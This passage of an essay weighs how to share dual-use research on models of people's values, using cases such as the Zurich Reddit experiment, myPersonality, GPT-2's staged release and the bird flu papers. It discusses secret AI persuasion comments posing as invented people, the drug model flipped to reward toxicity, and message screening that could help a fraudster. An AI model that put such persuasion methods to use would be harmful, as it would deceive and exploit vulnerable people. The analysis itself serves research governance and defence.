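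One commenter thought that requiring everyone's consent, and then waiting for outsiders, would make releases very slow. Another pointed out that the more people know a secret, the harder it becomes to release. A third complained that the policy gives a procedure but doesn't explain how to judge whether an idea is dangerous. The policy covers only information that could speed up the development of artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human abilities), and all five of Conjecture's examples concern training neural networks faster. The policy would not cover a technique for manipulating people through their values unless the technique also made AI more capable.

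A reader asked for a report on how Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* was working after six months, but recognised that such a report might leak something. The policy was still on the company's website in May 2025.

### The debate over interpretability

In 2023, the AI safety researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan asked how much work on mechanistic interpretability should be public. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what the parts of a neural network do. Developers could use that knowledge to detect deception in a model or to design a more powerful one.

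Hobbhahn and Chan thought there was no general answer to whether to publish. They weighed how easily a piece of work advances alignment against how much it could advance capabilities. They recommended publishing widely when the potential to advance capabilities is low, and sharing it first with a few trusted people when it is high. Interpretability had contributed to very few capability gains so far, but they found this only mildly reassuring, because the tools might have been too weak to help anyone. They also expected a few publication decisions to matter far more than the rest, so a researcher who has published five minor papers without harm has learned little about the risk of publishing a major one.

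*Dual-Useness is a Ratio* argues that for a technique such as RLHF, which advances both alignment and capabilities, the proportions matter more than the label. But the ratio can mislead too. Suppose alignment needs another ten years and dangerous AI will arrive in eight. A finding that saves alignment researchers twelve months and capabilities researchers six cuts the two-year shortfall to 18 months. A finding that saves them three months and one month respectively has a better ratio, but leaves a shortfall of 22 months. The first finding does more good, although it also speeds up capabilities more.

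Hobbhahn and Chan collected a wide range of replies. Richard Ngo favoured publishing almost everything. Stephen Casper noted that methods for making models easier to interpret often make them perform worse, which makes the methods less risky to share. Lucius Bushnaq was more worried about the field succeeding. He thought proper alignment might require understanding language models well enough to write one by hand, and that anyone with that understanding could probably build much more powerful ones.

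Neel Nanda thought that choosing what to research mattered more than deciding whether to publish it, and that newcomers worried far too much about accidental harm. Soares wanted a large community that shared its results only among its members. He expected the field to need secrecy before it succeeded, though he didn't think it was close to dangerous insights yet and acknowledged elsewhere that closing it now would hinder its growth. Another critic thought that publishing even admired work on the circuits inside language models had probably been harmful, because the work had inspired attempts to design better architectures.

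The criterion is useful for a theory of motivation that might improve AI systems, but it leaves out the main danger of a personal value model. A dataset of individuals' anxieties might pass easily because it helps alignment a little and capabilities not at all, yet still give a fraudster what he needs to exploit those people. The effect of a finding also depends on who receives it and what they do with it, as *Safety isn't safety without a social model* argues about technical safety research in general.

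### Whether to do the research at all

Charlie Steiner thinks researchers should mostly avoid work whose results would be bad for other people to know. He allows exceptions, such as when a result is surprising or the researcher has changed their mind about the risk. But he considers the strategic case for planned secret research weak, partly because secrets lose their value quickly. Casper and Nanda said much the same in the interpretability debate. One MIRI-funded researcher published nearly everything and avoided lines of work that seemed likely to increase risk.

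MIRI would answer that nobody can tell beforehand which ideas are dangerous, and that trying to guess stops people from thinking. This is plausible for basic theory, but much less so for a system that finds the message a particular person is least able to resist, because its misuse is obvious before anyone writes any code. Steiner's rule would stop most such projects at the start, though it would also stop a researcher who wanted to build such a system to learn how to defend against it.

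### The Zurich experiment

Sometimes the reason for withholding is how the research was done, rather than what its results could enable. In April 2025, the moderators of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, revealed that researchers from the University of Zurich had secretly been posting AI-written comments there for months. Users award a mark to any comment that changes their view, which gave the researchers a measure of persuasion. In some comments, the AI posed as an invented person, such as a rape victim or a trauma counsellor.

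In one version of the experiment, a language model guessed a user's age, gender, location and politics from their earlier posts, and the AI tailored its comment to those guesses. In a draft of the results, ordinary users' comments changed someone's view about 3% of the time, untailored AI comments about 17%, and tailored AI comments about 18%, so the crude model of each person added almost nothing.

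The moderators asked the university to block publication, arguing that publishing the study would encourage other researchers to experiment on people without their consent. The university at first considered blocking publication disproportionate, given the value of the findings. After a public outcry, the researchers decided not to publish.

The moderators' argument would have been just as strong if the AI comments had persuaded nobody. It would not apply if someone repeated the study with volunteers, even though an equally persuasive method would then be published. Anyone arguing for secrecy because of misuse would have had to show that publication gave manipulators something new. That would have been difficult because the draft's main results were already public, the method relied on commercially available language models, and the personal profiles had made little difference.

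## Releasing to vetted users or in stages

Researchers can also share a value model with only some people, or release it in stages. They keep more control if they run the model themselves and let others query it, because they can end that access later but can't take back copies they have sent out.

### Levels of access

Several arrangements lie between secrecy and full release. In the table, the holder is whoever keeps the original data or weights.

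| Level | What outsiders get | What the holder can enforce | What the holder can't control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper only | Theory, method and results | Who sees the data and weights | Who repeats the method with other data |
| Smaller model first | A weaker version's weights | Whether and when stronger versions follow | Any use of the weaker version |
| Hosted service | Answers to queries | Accounts, permitted questions, volume of use | What users do with the answers |
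| Vetted download | A full copy | Who receives it, and on what terms | Security, copying and use after the download |
| Secure facility | Results of analyses on the holder's computers | Who enters, which code runs, what leaves | What users do with the results |

Publishing only a paper protects the people in a dataset, but it does little to stop someone with their own data from using the method. An advertiser that read the formula behind Ruth's three weights could fit it to its own customers. Releasing a smaller model first gives the holder some evidence about misuse before releasing the stronger version, though not much if the smaller model is too poor to be worth misusing.

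With a hosted service, the model stays on the holder's computers and users send it questions. The holder can refuse some questions, keep a log and close accounts. A user may still collect enough answers to train an imitation, so limiting the number of questions helps even when each one looks harmless.

In a secure facility, the data also stay on site. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes facilities where approved users run their code on the data and can take out only outputs that pass a risk check. OpenSAFELY in England already works this way for health records. Bloomfield and colleagues would bar users from taking out the weights of any model trained there on highly hazardous data.

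Developers lose control of data and model weights once someone copies the files. A copy works as well as the original and runs on a computer the developer can't see, so the developer can't log its use or revoke access. Any contract the recipient signed doesn't bind a stranger who later finds the files. Anyone with the weights can also remove the developer's built-in restrictions through further training.

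### myPersonality

The main test of vetted access to personality data began as a student's side project in 2007, when David Stillwell, who had just finished his first degree, made a Facebook app called myPersonality so that his friends could take a personality questionnaire. Michal Kosinski, who later co-wrote the study of faces and sexual orientation, joined the project in 2009. According to Stillwell and Kosinski's *myPersonality Project website* (2015, updated 2018), six million people had taken one of the app's questionnaires when it closed in 2012. Users got feedback on their scores, and about 40% agreed, in a consent statement and again in a pop-up window, to donate data from their Facebook profiles.

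The resulting database linked what people wrote to their personality scores. According to ITPro's *4 million Facebook users' details 'exposed by Cambridge academics'*, it held scores on the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) for 3.1 million people. It also held the age, gender, location and relationship status of 4.3 million people, and 22 million status updates from 150,000. These figures are hard to reconcile with the keepers' own, since 40% of six million is only 2.4 million.

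Stillwell and Kosinski shared the data, without names, for non-commercial research. Applicants registered as collaborators and agreed not to trace the data back to individuals. Company researchers could also apply if they accepted strict data-protection terms. Almost 300 people from around 150 institutions registered, including researchers at Google, Microsoft and Yahoo, and collaborators published more than 100 papers.

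The keepers refused a 2013 request for the data from Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that later claimed to have helped Donald Trump win the presidency. Stillwell told New Scientist that they refused because the purpose was political, according to SC Media's *Intimate data from 3 million Facebook myPersonality app users left exposed*. On their website, Stillwell and Kosinski say they refused Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge academic who approached them in 2014 for data to use in his work with the firm. The two accounts may well describe the same episode.

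But Kogan had already passed the vetting once, and he and his students had access in 2013 and 2014 for academic projects. In 2014 he was asked to delete the data, and he assured the University of Cambridge that he had done so and had never used it for Cambridge Analytica. Once someone has downloaded a dataset, the original holder can usually get only this kind of assurance.

The worst failure came from a legitimate user, a university lecturer who gave the login details to students on a course about analysing Facebook data. The details ended up on GitHub, a public website for sharing code, and for about four years anyone could find them with a simple web search. Stillwell and Kosinski learned of this in April 2018 and closed the account. They call it the only such incident in nine years of collaboration, but they did not notice this one for years.

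One careless user in almost 300 is a good record. But if 280 people each have a 99.9% chance of keeping a login safe, the chance that all of them do is only 76%, by the method Conjecture applied to its employees. If each has a 99% chance, it falls to 6%.

Removing the names did little to protect the people in the database from anyone who found the login. Each person had a single ID that linked their test scores to profile details and, for some, status updates. Varsity, the Cambridge student newspaper, reports that Pam Dixon of the World Privacy Forum considered this anonymisation easy to reverse, and that an automated process could have re-identified millions of people. The press reports show that strangers could have taken the data, but not that anyone took it to cause harm.

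Stillwell and Kosinski stopped sharing in April 2018. They said that maintaining the dataset, vetting projects, answering inquiries and complying with regulations had become too much work for the two of them. In the same month they learned of the leaked login and Facebook suspended the app, so other pressures may have contributed. The University of Cambridge said that it neither owned nor controlled the app or its data, which were stored on private servers.

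Facebook permanently banned the app that August, saying its creators had shared data with only limited protections and had refused an audit. Stillwell denied refusing, and called the ban nonsensical because nobody had used the app since 2012. The ban couldn't affect the copies that researchers already had. More than eight years after sharing ended, Ye and colleagues list myPersonality among the training data for Chiron, the behaviour model they released in November 2026. They may have obtained the data without the leaked login, because hundreds of researchers had received access legitimately. Still, someone who donated their status updates in 2010 could hardly have expected them to be used to train a language model, and has no practical way to remove them from it.

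### Where Cambridge Analytica's data came from

Cambridge Analytica used a different dataset, which Kogan gathered with his own personality-testing app. Fleishman (2018), in *Facebook Bans Second App Ever Over Privacy Issues*, explains that Facebook at the time let app developers collect details about a user's friends as well as the user. Kogan obtained data on as many as 87 million people this way, most of whom had never opened his app. Stillwell says that myPersonality never sought or obtained data from friends, and Facebook found no evidence that it had. Stillwell and Kosinski also say that Cambridge Analytica never had access to their data, algorithms or expertise.

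The refusal therefore protected the people in the myPersonality database, but it didn't stop the firm from getting similar data elsewhere. Fleishman writes that myPersonality spurred the creation of Kogan's app. If so, myPersonality was more useful to Cambridge Analytica as an example than as a source of data, and no restriction on the data could have prevented that.

### GPT-2 in stages

OpenAI tried a staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, which could continue a headline or an opening sentence with fairly coherent text. In February it published a paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the training data and the full model. The Verge reported that OpenAI was worried about misleading news articles, spam and abuse. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

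Many AI researchers objected to the February decision. Anima Anandkumar, of Caltech and the chip company Nvidia, said it put academics at a disadvantage, because few of them could afford to rebuild the model, while a government running a propaganda campaign easily could. Delip Rao, who worked on detecting fake news, thought OpenAI had not shown the model to be dangerous. He said much fake news is pieced together from other stories, so better writing would add little, and that spam filters look at more than the text. Both also blamed OpenAI for the alarming press coverage.

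Miles Brundage, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, replied that the lab had consulted outside experts and was considering letting more people test the model. He conceded that OpenAI should have distinguished more clearly between the risks of GPT-2 and those of later, stronger systems. His main defence was that releasing the full model would be irreversible.

The lack of visible misuse doesn't settle the argument, because the delay may have given people time to prepare, or Rao may have been right that there was little to prepare for. Some misuse may also have gone unnoticed, since spam isn't labeled with the model that generated it. Brundage's point about irreversibility holds in either case.

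Staged release suits a trained model better than a file of personal records. A developer can release a weak model first, which may be fairly harmless, and learn from how people use it before releasing a stronger one. But a researcher who publishes the records of 1,000 people as a trial for publishing 100,000 has already exposed those 1,000 people.

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, only to participants in Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their programs before the model's general release. Mint called the approach sensible but noted that Anthropic stood to gain from the model's reputation and would eventually charge participants five times more for it than for its predecessor.

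### Simulations of 1,000 people

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built the system in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* with controlled access in mind. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and views on society. To simulate one of them, the team gives a language model the whole transcript and tells it to imitate that person. The agents matched people's answers to a long social survey 69% of the time. People matched their own answers 81% of the time when they retook the survey two weeks later, so the agents were about 85% as accurate as the people themselves.

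Such an agent consists of an interview transcript and instructions, so releasing the agent would release the interview. Park and colleagues replaced participants' names but told participants that complete anonymity would be hard to achieve. Releasing only part of an interview, or a summary of it, would also be revealing. In tests on 100 of the participants, agents given a random fifth of each interview still reached 79% on the same measure, and agents given a bullet-point summary reached 83%.

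The 2024 plan was therefore to keep the interviews at Stanford and let researchers query the agents through a hosted service. It set out three choices: which questions users may ask, whether they see individual or combined answers, and who may use the service. Academics who signed an agreement would get combined answers to fixed tasks, such as the survey. To put their own questions to individual agents, they would need approval and would have to state the project's purpose and how it might harm participants. Park and colleagues feared that without such limits, someone might identify a participant through probing questions, or make an agent produce defamatory statements and attribute them to the real person.

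Answers combined across agents can also reveal an individual agent's views. Suppose a researcher asks about a group of 40 agents and learns that 15 support a policy. If the researcher then adds a condition that excludes one agent and learns that 14 of the remaining 39 support it, the excluded agent must be a supporter. A minimum group size wouldn't prevent this, because both groups are large, but adding random noise to the answers, as in differential privacy, would help.

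Hosting also makes consent easier to withdraw. For 25 years after the study, participants can ask the team to remove their data, and the team promised to tell them if more capable models created new privacy risks. Stanford can delete a record from its own server, whereas Stillwell and Kosinski had shared their data with almost 300 collaborators and could not have deleted the copies on those collaborators' computers.

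Park and colleagues describe the current arrangements in a later revision of the paper, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, a model from September 2026. The code, study materials and aggregate results are public. Academics can apply for the participants' de-identified answers to the surveys, games and experiments, and for the simulations' answers to the same questions. The team has not publicly released the interviews or the simulations that use them, and says it will never use them commercially.

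These controls protect only the 1,052 participants. Anyone can use the open code to build an agent from another person's words, and a few hours of that person's podcast might be enough.

### A restricted tier for data on values

Biologists face a similar decision about the data that AI models learn from. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in Science, proposed that governments limit public access to "a narrow band of new and sensitive pathogen data" (quoted in Newsmax). Its twelve authors modelled the proposal on privacy rules because scientists already accept limits on access to medical records. More than 100 researchers had already endorsed controls on data to prevent harmful uses of AI after a conference in Asilomar.

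The companion paper by Bloomfield and colleagues sorts data into five levels. Most biological data would stay at level 0, with no restrictions. The right-hand column below illustrates how the levels might apply to research on values, and is not part of their proposal.

| Level | Pathogen data | Possible counterpart for values |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not on the list | Theories of motivation, questionnaires, averages for large groups |
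| 1 | Genomes and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants or fungi | Individuals' trait scores with no text or personal details |
| 2 | How animal viruses cross between species, survive outdoors or escape detection | Individuals' writing or choices, with their trait scores |
| 3 | What makes viruses that infect humans spread, cause disease or resist treatment | The same records with health, sexuality or politics, or with enough detail to identify someone |
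| 4 | Which changes make potential pandemic viruses worse than known strains | Individuals' profiles, with a record of which messages changed their behaviour |

The higher levels contain what biologists call functional data, which connect a virus's genes to what the virus does. Equivalent data about values would connect a person's profile to what persuades them. For example, a record of Ruth's responses to past advertisements would show the resort what persuades her, which her three weights could not. The Zurich researchers' raw records, with users' profiles, the AI's comments and the resulting changes of mind, would belong at level 4. myPersonality would be at level 3, because it included enough detail to identify people.

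Some evidence suggests that restricting data limits what biological models can do. The models ESM3 and Evo 2 did worse on tasks involving viruses when their developers left certain viral data out of training. But when researchers trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect humans, it got better at predicting sequences from such viruses that were not in its training data. Leaving data out therefore achieves little if others can download the data and train the model on it, which is why Bloomfield and colleagues want to control the data before AI developers can get it.

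They admit that their levels may be wrong. Some models use only a virus's genetic sequence to predict how well it will do, and if those predictions are good enough, restricting functional data won't help much. Restricting trait scores would likewise help less if a language model could infer someone's anxieties from ordinary posts. Researchers could test this by training a model with and without the restricted records and measuring how much the records improve its predictions of what persuades people.

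A bigger difference is that advertisers and online platforms also hold data on values, because they record how people respond to messages every day as part of their business. A rule for academics would not cover that data. To control data on values the way Bloomfield and colleagues want to control data on pathogens, the rule would have to bind companies too. It would also come too late for the myPersonality data, which has already been shared. Bloomfield and colleagues presumably limit their own proposal to new data for the same reason.

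Their technical suggestions are useful in any case. If each myPersonality user had needed a physical key as well as a password, the login details on GitHub would have been useless to a stranger. Monitoring software might have flagged logins from unexpected countries, and a download limit would have slowed anyone trying to copy the whole database.

### Vetting, inequality and money

Publishing a dataset takes effort once, but vetting continues for as long as people want access. If checking an applicant properly takes a day and following up takes half a day each year, 280 users would require 280 days of work to admit and another 140 days every year. Stillwell and Kosinski were vetting applicants alongside their academic jobs. A data holder who can't fund this work should probably not promise it, and would do better to give the data to an institution that can, or to publish only the paper.

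More vetting would not have prevented the leak, though. Reviewers can confirm from an application that someone is a professor with a respectable project, but they can't tell whether that person will be careful with a password four years later. It seems better to spend the money on a hosted service or secure facility, where one user's mistake exposes less.

These facilities cost money, including for specialised computers if users want to train large models inside them. Access rules also favour people with institutions behind them. Park and colleagues note that requiring approval from an ethics board would protect participants better, but would burden machine-learning researchers, who don't normally need it. A journalist investigating manipulation might have no ethics board. The largest technology companies, however, employ many people who can pass an academic vetting process, as some of these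 employees did for myPersonality. The proposal in Science says that governments should make sure security rules don't exclude researchers from poorer institutions and countries, which would probably mean paying for their access.

Commercial motives make restrictions harder to trust. SC Media reported that Stillwell and Kosinski had offered the myPersonality data to companies for advertising. They say they never shared any user's data for a commercial purpose, although they built some prototypes after startups approached them. Outsiders could hardly check this claim, because the two of them kept the data, chose who got it and decided what counted as commercial.

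The 1,000-person study has a similar conflict of interest but better protection against it. Three of its authors co-founded Simile, a company that simulates people's behaviour, and another holds shares in it. Simile raised $100 million in February 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI digital twin startup Simile raises $100M in funding* (2026), and its potential customers include companies that want to test products before launch. Restricting access to the interviews protects the participants, but it also keeps valuable data from Simile's competitors. Park and colleagues say they designed the study and collected the data before Simile existed. Stanford holds the data, and the consent terms allow only academic research, so the founders can't simply take the interviews to Simile. But somebody still has to decide which academic projects get access, and that person shouldn't have a stake in a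 company that sells the same kind of prediction.

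## Publishing the method without its harmful applications

A researcher who lacks the resources to vet applicants for years can still publish a finding and leave out the parts that would most help someone misuse it. This requires no accounts, contracts or servers. How well it works depends on what the researcher leaves out and how easily a reader could reconstruct it.

### What can be left out

| What the paper omits | What a misuser loses | What a reviewer or replicator loses |
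|---|---|---|
| Any mention of a harmful use | The idea, if they hadn't already had it | The authors' own judgement of the risk |
| Worked examples of the harm | Proof that it works, and a pattern to copy | The evidence that the danger is real |
| Operational material, such as prompts, message templates and lists of targets | The trial and error that produced it | The means to repeat the exact experiment |
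| Code | Programming time | The chance to find mistakes the text doesn't show |
| Parameters, such as a model's weights | The fitted model, unless they have data to fit their own | A direct check on the reported accuracy |

Leaving out any mention of a harmful use usually achieves the least. A resort's marketing department can work out for itself that knowing Ruth's priorities would help it sell her a holiday. Omission protects more when nobody else has thought of the harmful use, but authors can rarely be sure of that.

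Operational material is often the best thing to leave out, because it takes a lot of work to produce and most readers can follow the argument without it. But if a persuasion study reports its average effect without its messages, replicators can't tell whether the effect came from the model of each person's values or from one unusually good sentence.

Leaving out code can hide errors. When OpenAI's researchers accidentally reversed the sign of GPT-2's reward, the mistake was in the code, so a reviewer who saw only the intended formula would not have found it. But someone who wants to misuse the method can often write new code from a good description.

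Withholding a model's parameters matters most when the data behind them are scarce. A paper that gives the logistic formula without Ruth's three weights doesn't reveal that she cares most about time with her children, but anyone who has her past bookings can refit the weights.

### The bird flu papers

Biologists tried omission with much more dangerous research in 2011. The bird flu virus H5N1 had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from one person to another. Ron Fouchier's group in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison altered the virus so that it passed through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Fouchier submitted his paper to Science, and Kawaoka sent his to Nature.

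The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent expert committee, to review both papers. In December 2011 the board advised the journals to publish the general conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. In a statement reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), the board explained that nobody had been certain H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals. Governments could start preparing once they knew it could, whereas the details might help someone make such a virus. The board called its advice unprecedented in the life sciences.

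*The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* notes that the board had no legal authority over publication, but the researchers and journals agreed to the cuts. According to Holtcamp (2012), in *One Study, Two Paths*, *Science* wanted, as a condition, a written plan from the government for giving the missing details to responsible scientists who needed them for their work.

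In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought together 22 people, some of them directly involved in the research, to read the full and redacted versions of the two papers. They agreed that redacting them was not viable. Some pointed out that the experiments used familiar methods, so a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing. They also saw no practical way to send the details to health laboratories around the world while keeping them confidential. Those laboratories could use the list of mutations to watch for dangerous changes in circulating viruses. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* reports that Fouchier wanted affected countries to have the list for that reason, and that he thought terrorists had much easier options than modifying bird flu.

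The board reversed its advice at the end of March. It unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and voted 12 to 6 for communicating Fouchier's data and methods after some scientific clarifications. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the majority's reasons. The mutations in the revised papers did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air between ferrets. New evidence from the field had made knowledge of the mutations look more useful for surveillance. The majority also feared that other countries would see the United States as hiding information they needed and cooperate less on preparing for pandemics.

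Board member Ken Berns gave Holtcamp a more practical explanation. He said there was no good international mechanism for passing on the details and that "no agency was willing to take it on".

The six dissenters thought that Fouchier's paper could directly help someone misuse the research in the near future, and that existing surveillance was too weak to benefit much from it soon. Even the majority said that Fouchier should not add any information that would enable someone to build a virus both highly pathogenic and airborne.

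The reversal is weak evidence against omission in general, because both the manuscripts and the board's information had changed between the two decisions. It is better evidence that authors should arrange for legitimate users to get the details before cutting them.

### Recent practice in AI research

In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues published a warning about software that designs drugs. They took a model that normally penalised predicted toxicity and made it reward toxicity instead. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* recounts that the model produced tens of thousands of candidate molecules in under six hours, including known chemical weapons. The researchers made none of the molecules and said they had withheld details of the approach, although the journal's reviewers could see them. In a sceptical reply, *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) called the fear of AI inventing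 chemical weapons unreasonable and remarked that we already have enough of them. The published warning still revealed the idea, which takes only a sentence to explain.

In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured how outsiders can influence the sources that AI search services cite. They published their measurements but said they would not release their content-generation templates or other tools that would make misuse easier. They sent their findings, with suggested defences, to all ten services they studied, and six acknowledged receipt.

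Liu and colleagues justified publication partly by arguing that companies already sell this kind of influence, so manipulators can buy the know-how. They also thought that nobody could judge how serious the problem was without the measurements, which would help defenders decide what to fix first. They had evidence that such services were on sale, but they didn't test their judgement that defenders gain more from the measurements than manipulators do.

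Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) withheld more in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. Their worm, a malicious program that copies itself from one computer to another, used a language model and ran only in a contained network. The public paper omits parts of their method, including how the AI agent organises its reasoning and which tools it has. Only the research team has the code, the agent's configuration and the experimental data. The team also chose not to develop features that would help the worm hide, unless they needed them to show that the threat was credible.

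Before releasing the preprint, Guan and colleagues asked several university offices for guidance and told several Canadian government bodies about the threat. They wanted to give other scientists enough evidence to examine the claim without giving malware writers much help. For each detail, they considered whether researchers could still understand the threat without it. Their university is setting up a process through which vetted researchers can request the implementation, which is roughly what the bird flu papers lacked. They also want the field to agree on rules for redaction, so that each team doesn't have to invent its own.

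Liu and colleagues could report to companies that were able to change their own products. A researcher with a value model may find that the company best able to prevent manipulation would also profit from it.

### How often researchers hold anything back

In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito (2026) examined 54 papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks. They found the papers by searching a database and following citations of two early papers in the field. Happe coded the papers against a written list of ethical questions and discussed difficult cases with Cito. Two language models then coded the same papers, and both researchers reviewed every disagreement.

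In 31 of the 54 papers (57%), the authors acknowledged that someone could misuse the work. Nineteen of these gave a concrete example of misuse or its impact, and 12 only mentioned the possibility. Eight papers (15%) reported a concrete countermeasure. A countermeasure counted as concrete if the authors reported a vulnerability or a bypassed safeguard to the people responsible, restricted or refused release for stated security reasons, or gave defenders advice specific to attacks by language models. General advice, such as hardening systems, did not count.

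| Papers | Number | Concrete countermeasure | Concrete or general |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 54 | 8 (15%) | 18 (33%) |
| Acknowledged misuse | 31 | 7 (23%) | 16 (52%) |
| Released code or prompts | 27 | 4 (15%) | 11 (41%) |
| Released neither | 27 | 4 (15%) | 7 (26%) |

The 15% is a share of all 54 papers. Among those that acknowledged misuse, the share was 23%. The count also depends on how one treats the 23 papers that didn't mention whether their code was available. Happe and Cito didn't count this omission as a precaution. Only four papers said that their authors had withheld or restricted code for security reasons. Happe and Cito's most generous count treats every unreleased program as deliberately withheld and includes general advice. On that count, 38 papers (70%) had some countermeasure. It also treats protecting one's own laboratory as a sign of awareness, which raises recognition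 to 52 papers (96%).

Happe and Cito found that researchers who released nothing were no more likely to report a concrete countermeasure than those who released code or prompts. The only concrete countermeasure reported by those who released nothing was withholding itself, and fewer of their papers gave defenders even general advice. Some researchers seem to treat withholding as a substitute for helping defenders, though the survey covered only what papers report, and they may have helped defenders privately.

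### When readers can rebuild the harmful use

With a value model, there may be no separate harmful part to leave out, because Ruth's assistant and the resort's marketing department used the same formula and weights. A paper that describes only the assistant still explains the formula, how to fit it and how accurately it predicts Ruth's choices. A reader can get the marketing version by searching over messages instead of offers. Anyone able to use the model could probably see this, just as a chemist who reads that a program penalises toxicity can see what would happen if it rewarded toxicity. Deleting the paragraph about advertising would therefore hinder honest critics more than competent advertisers.

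The reader would still not know how far each message shifts Ruth's beliefs about the resort. Finding that out requires trying messages on people. Omission can protect the results of those trials, because readers can't get them by rearranging the model.

Suppose a researcher tests 400 messages and finds a few that raise the share of people who send money to a stranger from 2% to 4%. Someone repeating the work would need about 1,140 people per message, or 456,000 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large with an ordinary statistical test. A lone fraudster would find this slow, expensive and hard to do unnoticed. Leaving the successful messages out of the paper would therefore hinder him a lot, but it would hinder a large advertising platform less, because the platform could run the same trial as part of its ordinary business.

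Suppose the researcher withholds the messages but releases a trained model that predicts how people respond to any text. The fraudster can score all 400 messages on his own computer and try only the best ten on real people. That takes 11,400 people, a fortieth as many as testing all 400 would. If the model ranks messages well, releasing it removes most of the protection gained by withholding the messages. Leaving out harmful applications is worth doing when the published work is a theory or a set of averages, but it achieves little if the weights of a good general predictor are also released.

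The same is true of lists of vulnerable groups. A finding that recently widowed people with high anxiety scores are the easiest to talk into moving their savings would spare a fraudster a long search. Readers can't reproduce such a list from the theory alone, but they can if they also have a general predictor and a set of profiles, by scoring each group. Because the finding would also help banks' fraud departments, the researcher could give the list to banks directly and publish only the finding that susceptibility varies between groups.

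This objection may apply less to Steven Byrnes's exception for the brain's learning algorithm than to most omissions. A reader who knows that approval feels good still doesn't know how the cortex learns, so Byrnes could publish his account of the social instincts and leave out the learning algorithm, provided that he can explain the instincts without it.

### Silence about a known risk

Authors who leave something out without saying so may mislead readers, whereas disclosing the omission gives readers a reason to be careful. A travel company that adopts the model behind Ruth's assistant might see nothing about manipulation in the paper's list of limitations and conclude that the researchers had looked for such problems and found none. An ethics board reviewing a follow-up study and the volunteers taking part in it could make the same mistake, and none of these readers would know to ask for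 safeguards.

The argument for leaving out harmful applications is that a warning can draw attention to a misuse that few people had noticed. This argument is strongest when the misuse is easy to carry out and hard to prevent. But *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) explains that in computer security, attackers have strong reasons to look for uses of any weakness, while defenders are usually busy with other work. If advertisers are equally motivated to find uses for a value model, leaving out the warning will mostly hide the risk from the people who might have prevented it.

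Public warnings can still come too early. Lent and colleagues cite a report that attackers used more than half of widely exploited vulnerabilities within a day of disclosure, which is one reason researchers normally tell the software's maker first. When there is no maker, they may go to a computer emergency response team or another trusted group. No equivalent team handles manipulation through models of people's values. For a researcher worried about the resort, the nearest substitute might be a consumer protection agency, but that agency could do little with a warning about a government that profiles its own citizens.

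Some security conferences now limit authors' freedom to leave out the risks of their work. According to Happe and Cito, USENIX Security's 2026 rules require authors to describe their mitigations or list the risks they have not mitigated. A paper on value models could do this in two sentences, saying that someone could use the model to manipulate the people it describes and that the authors have withheld the messages that worked best. A marketing department would already know that such manipulation is possible. If the misuse is less obvious, the authors could first tell the people able to prevent it, then describe it publicly once those people have had time to act.

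## Consulting others before publication

An author who decides alone what to release relies only on their own estimate of the risk, and their career usually benefits from publishing. Consulting others is an obvious remedy for the resulting bias. There is also a statistical reason to consult them, which applies even when every researcher is unbiased and cares only about the common good.

### The unilateralist's curse

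Suppose five researchers independently find the same method for predicting which message will persuade a particular person. Each can publish it, and will do so if they think it would do more good than harm. Some will overestimate its value and others will underestimate it, but only one needs to publish for the method to become public, so the most optimistic of the five effectively decides for everybody. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. It resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth.

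In their model, publication has a true value V, and each of N researchers estimates V with a random error. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is smaller than x. If V is negative, a researcher correctly holds back with probability F(−V), so the chance that at least one of them publishes is

P = 1 − F(−V)^N

Say V is −1, and the errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A researcher deciding alone publishes only if their error is above 1, which has a probability of 16%. With five researchers, the chance that at least one publishes is 58%, and with twenty it is 97%. If the five share their estimates and act on the average, their errors partly cancel. The average error has a standard deviation of 1/√5, or about 0.45, and the chance of publishing falls to about 1%. If they decide by majority vote instead, the chance is 3%.

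Consultation is just as useful to someone who has the only copy of a dataset. The unilateralist's curse doesn't apply, because nobody else can release the data, but asking four other people and acting on the average of all five judgments still cuts the chance of a mistaken release from 16% to 1%.

Bostrom and colleagues give the wild rabbits of Australia as a real case. Many people could have introduced them. In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two, thinking a few could do little harm, and they became the country's most hated pest. A case closer to publishing research is that of *The Progressive*. This American magazine pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works and printed the result in 1979, arguing that secrecy left nuclear policy to a small elite. The four governments thought to know the mechanism had all kept it secret. Bostrom and colleagues say it is perhaps too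 soon to judge whether the magazine was wrong.

The 1% figure assumes that the five researchers make mistakes independently. People who read the same papers and go to the same conferences probably make some of the same mistakes, and averaging can't remove a mistake that everyone makes.

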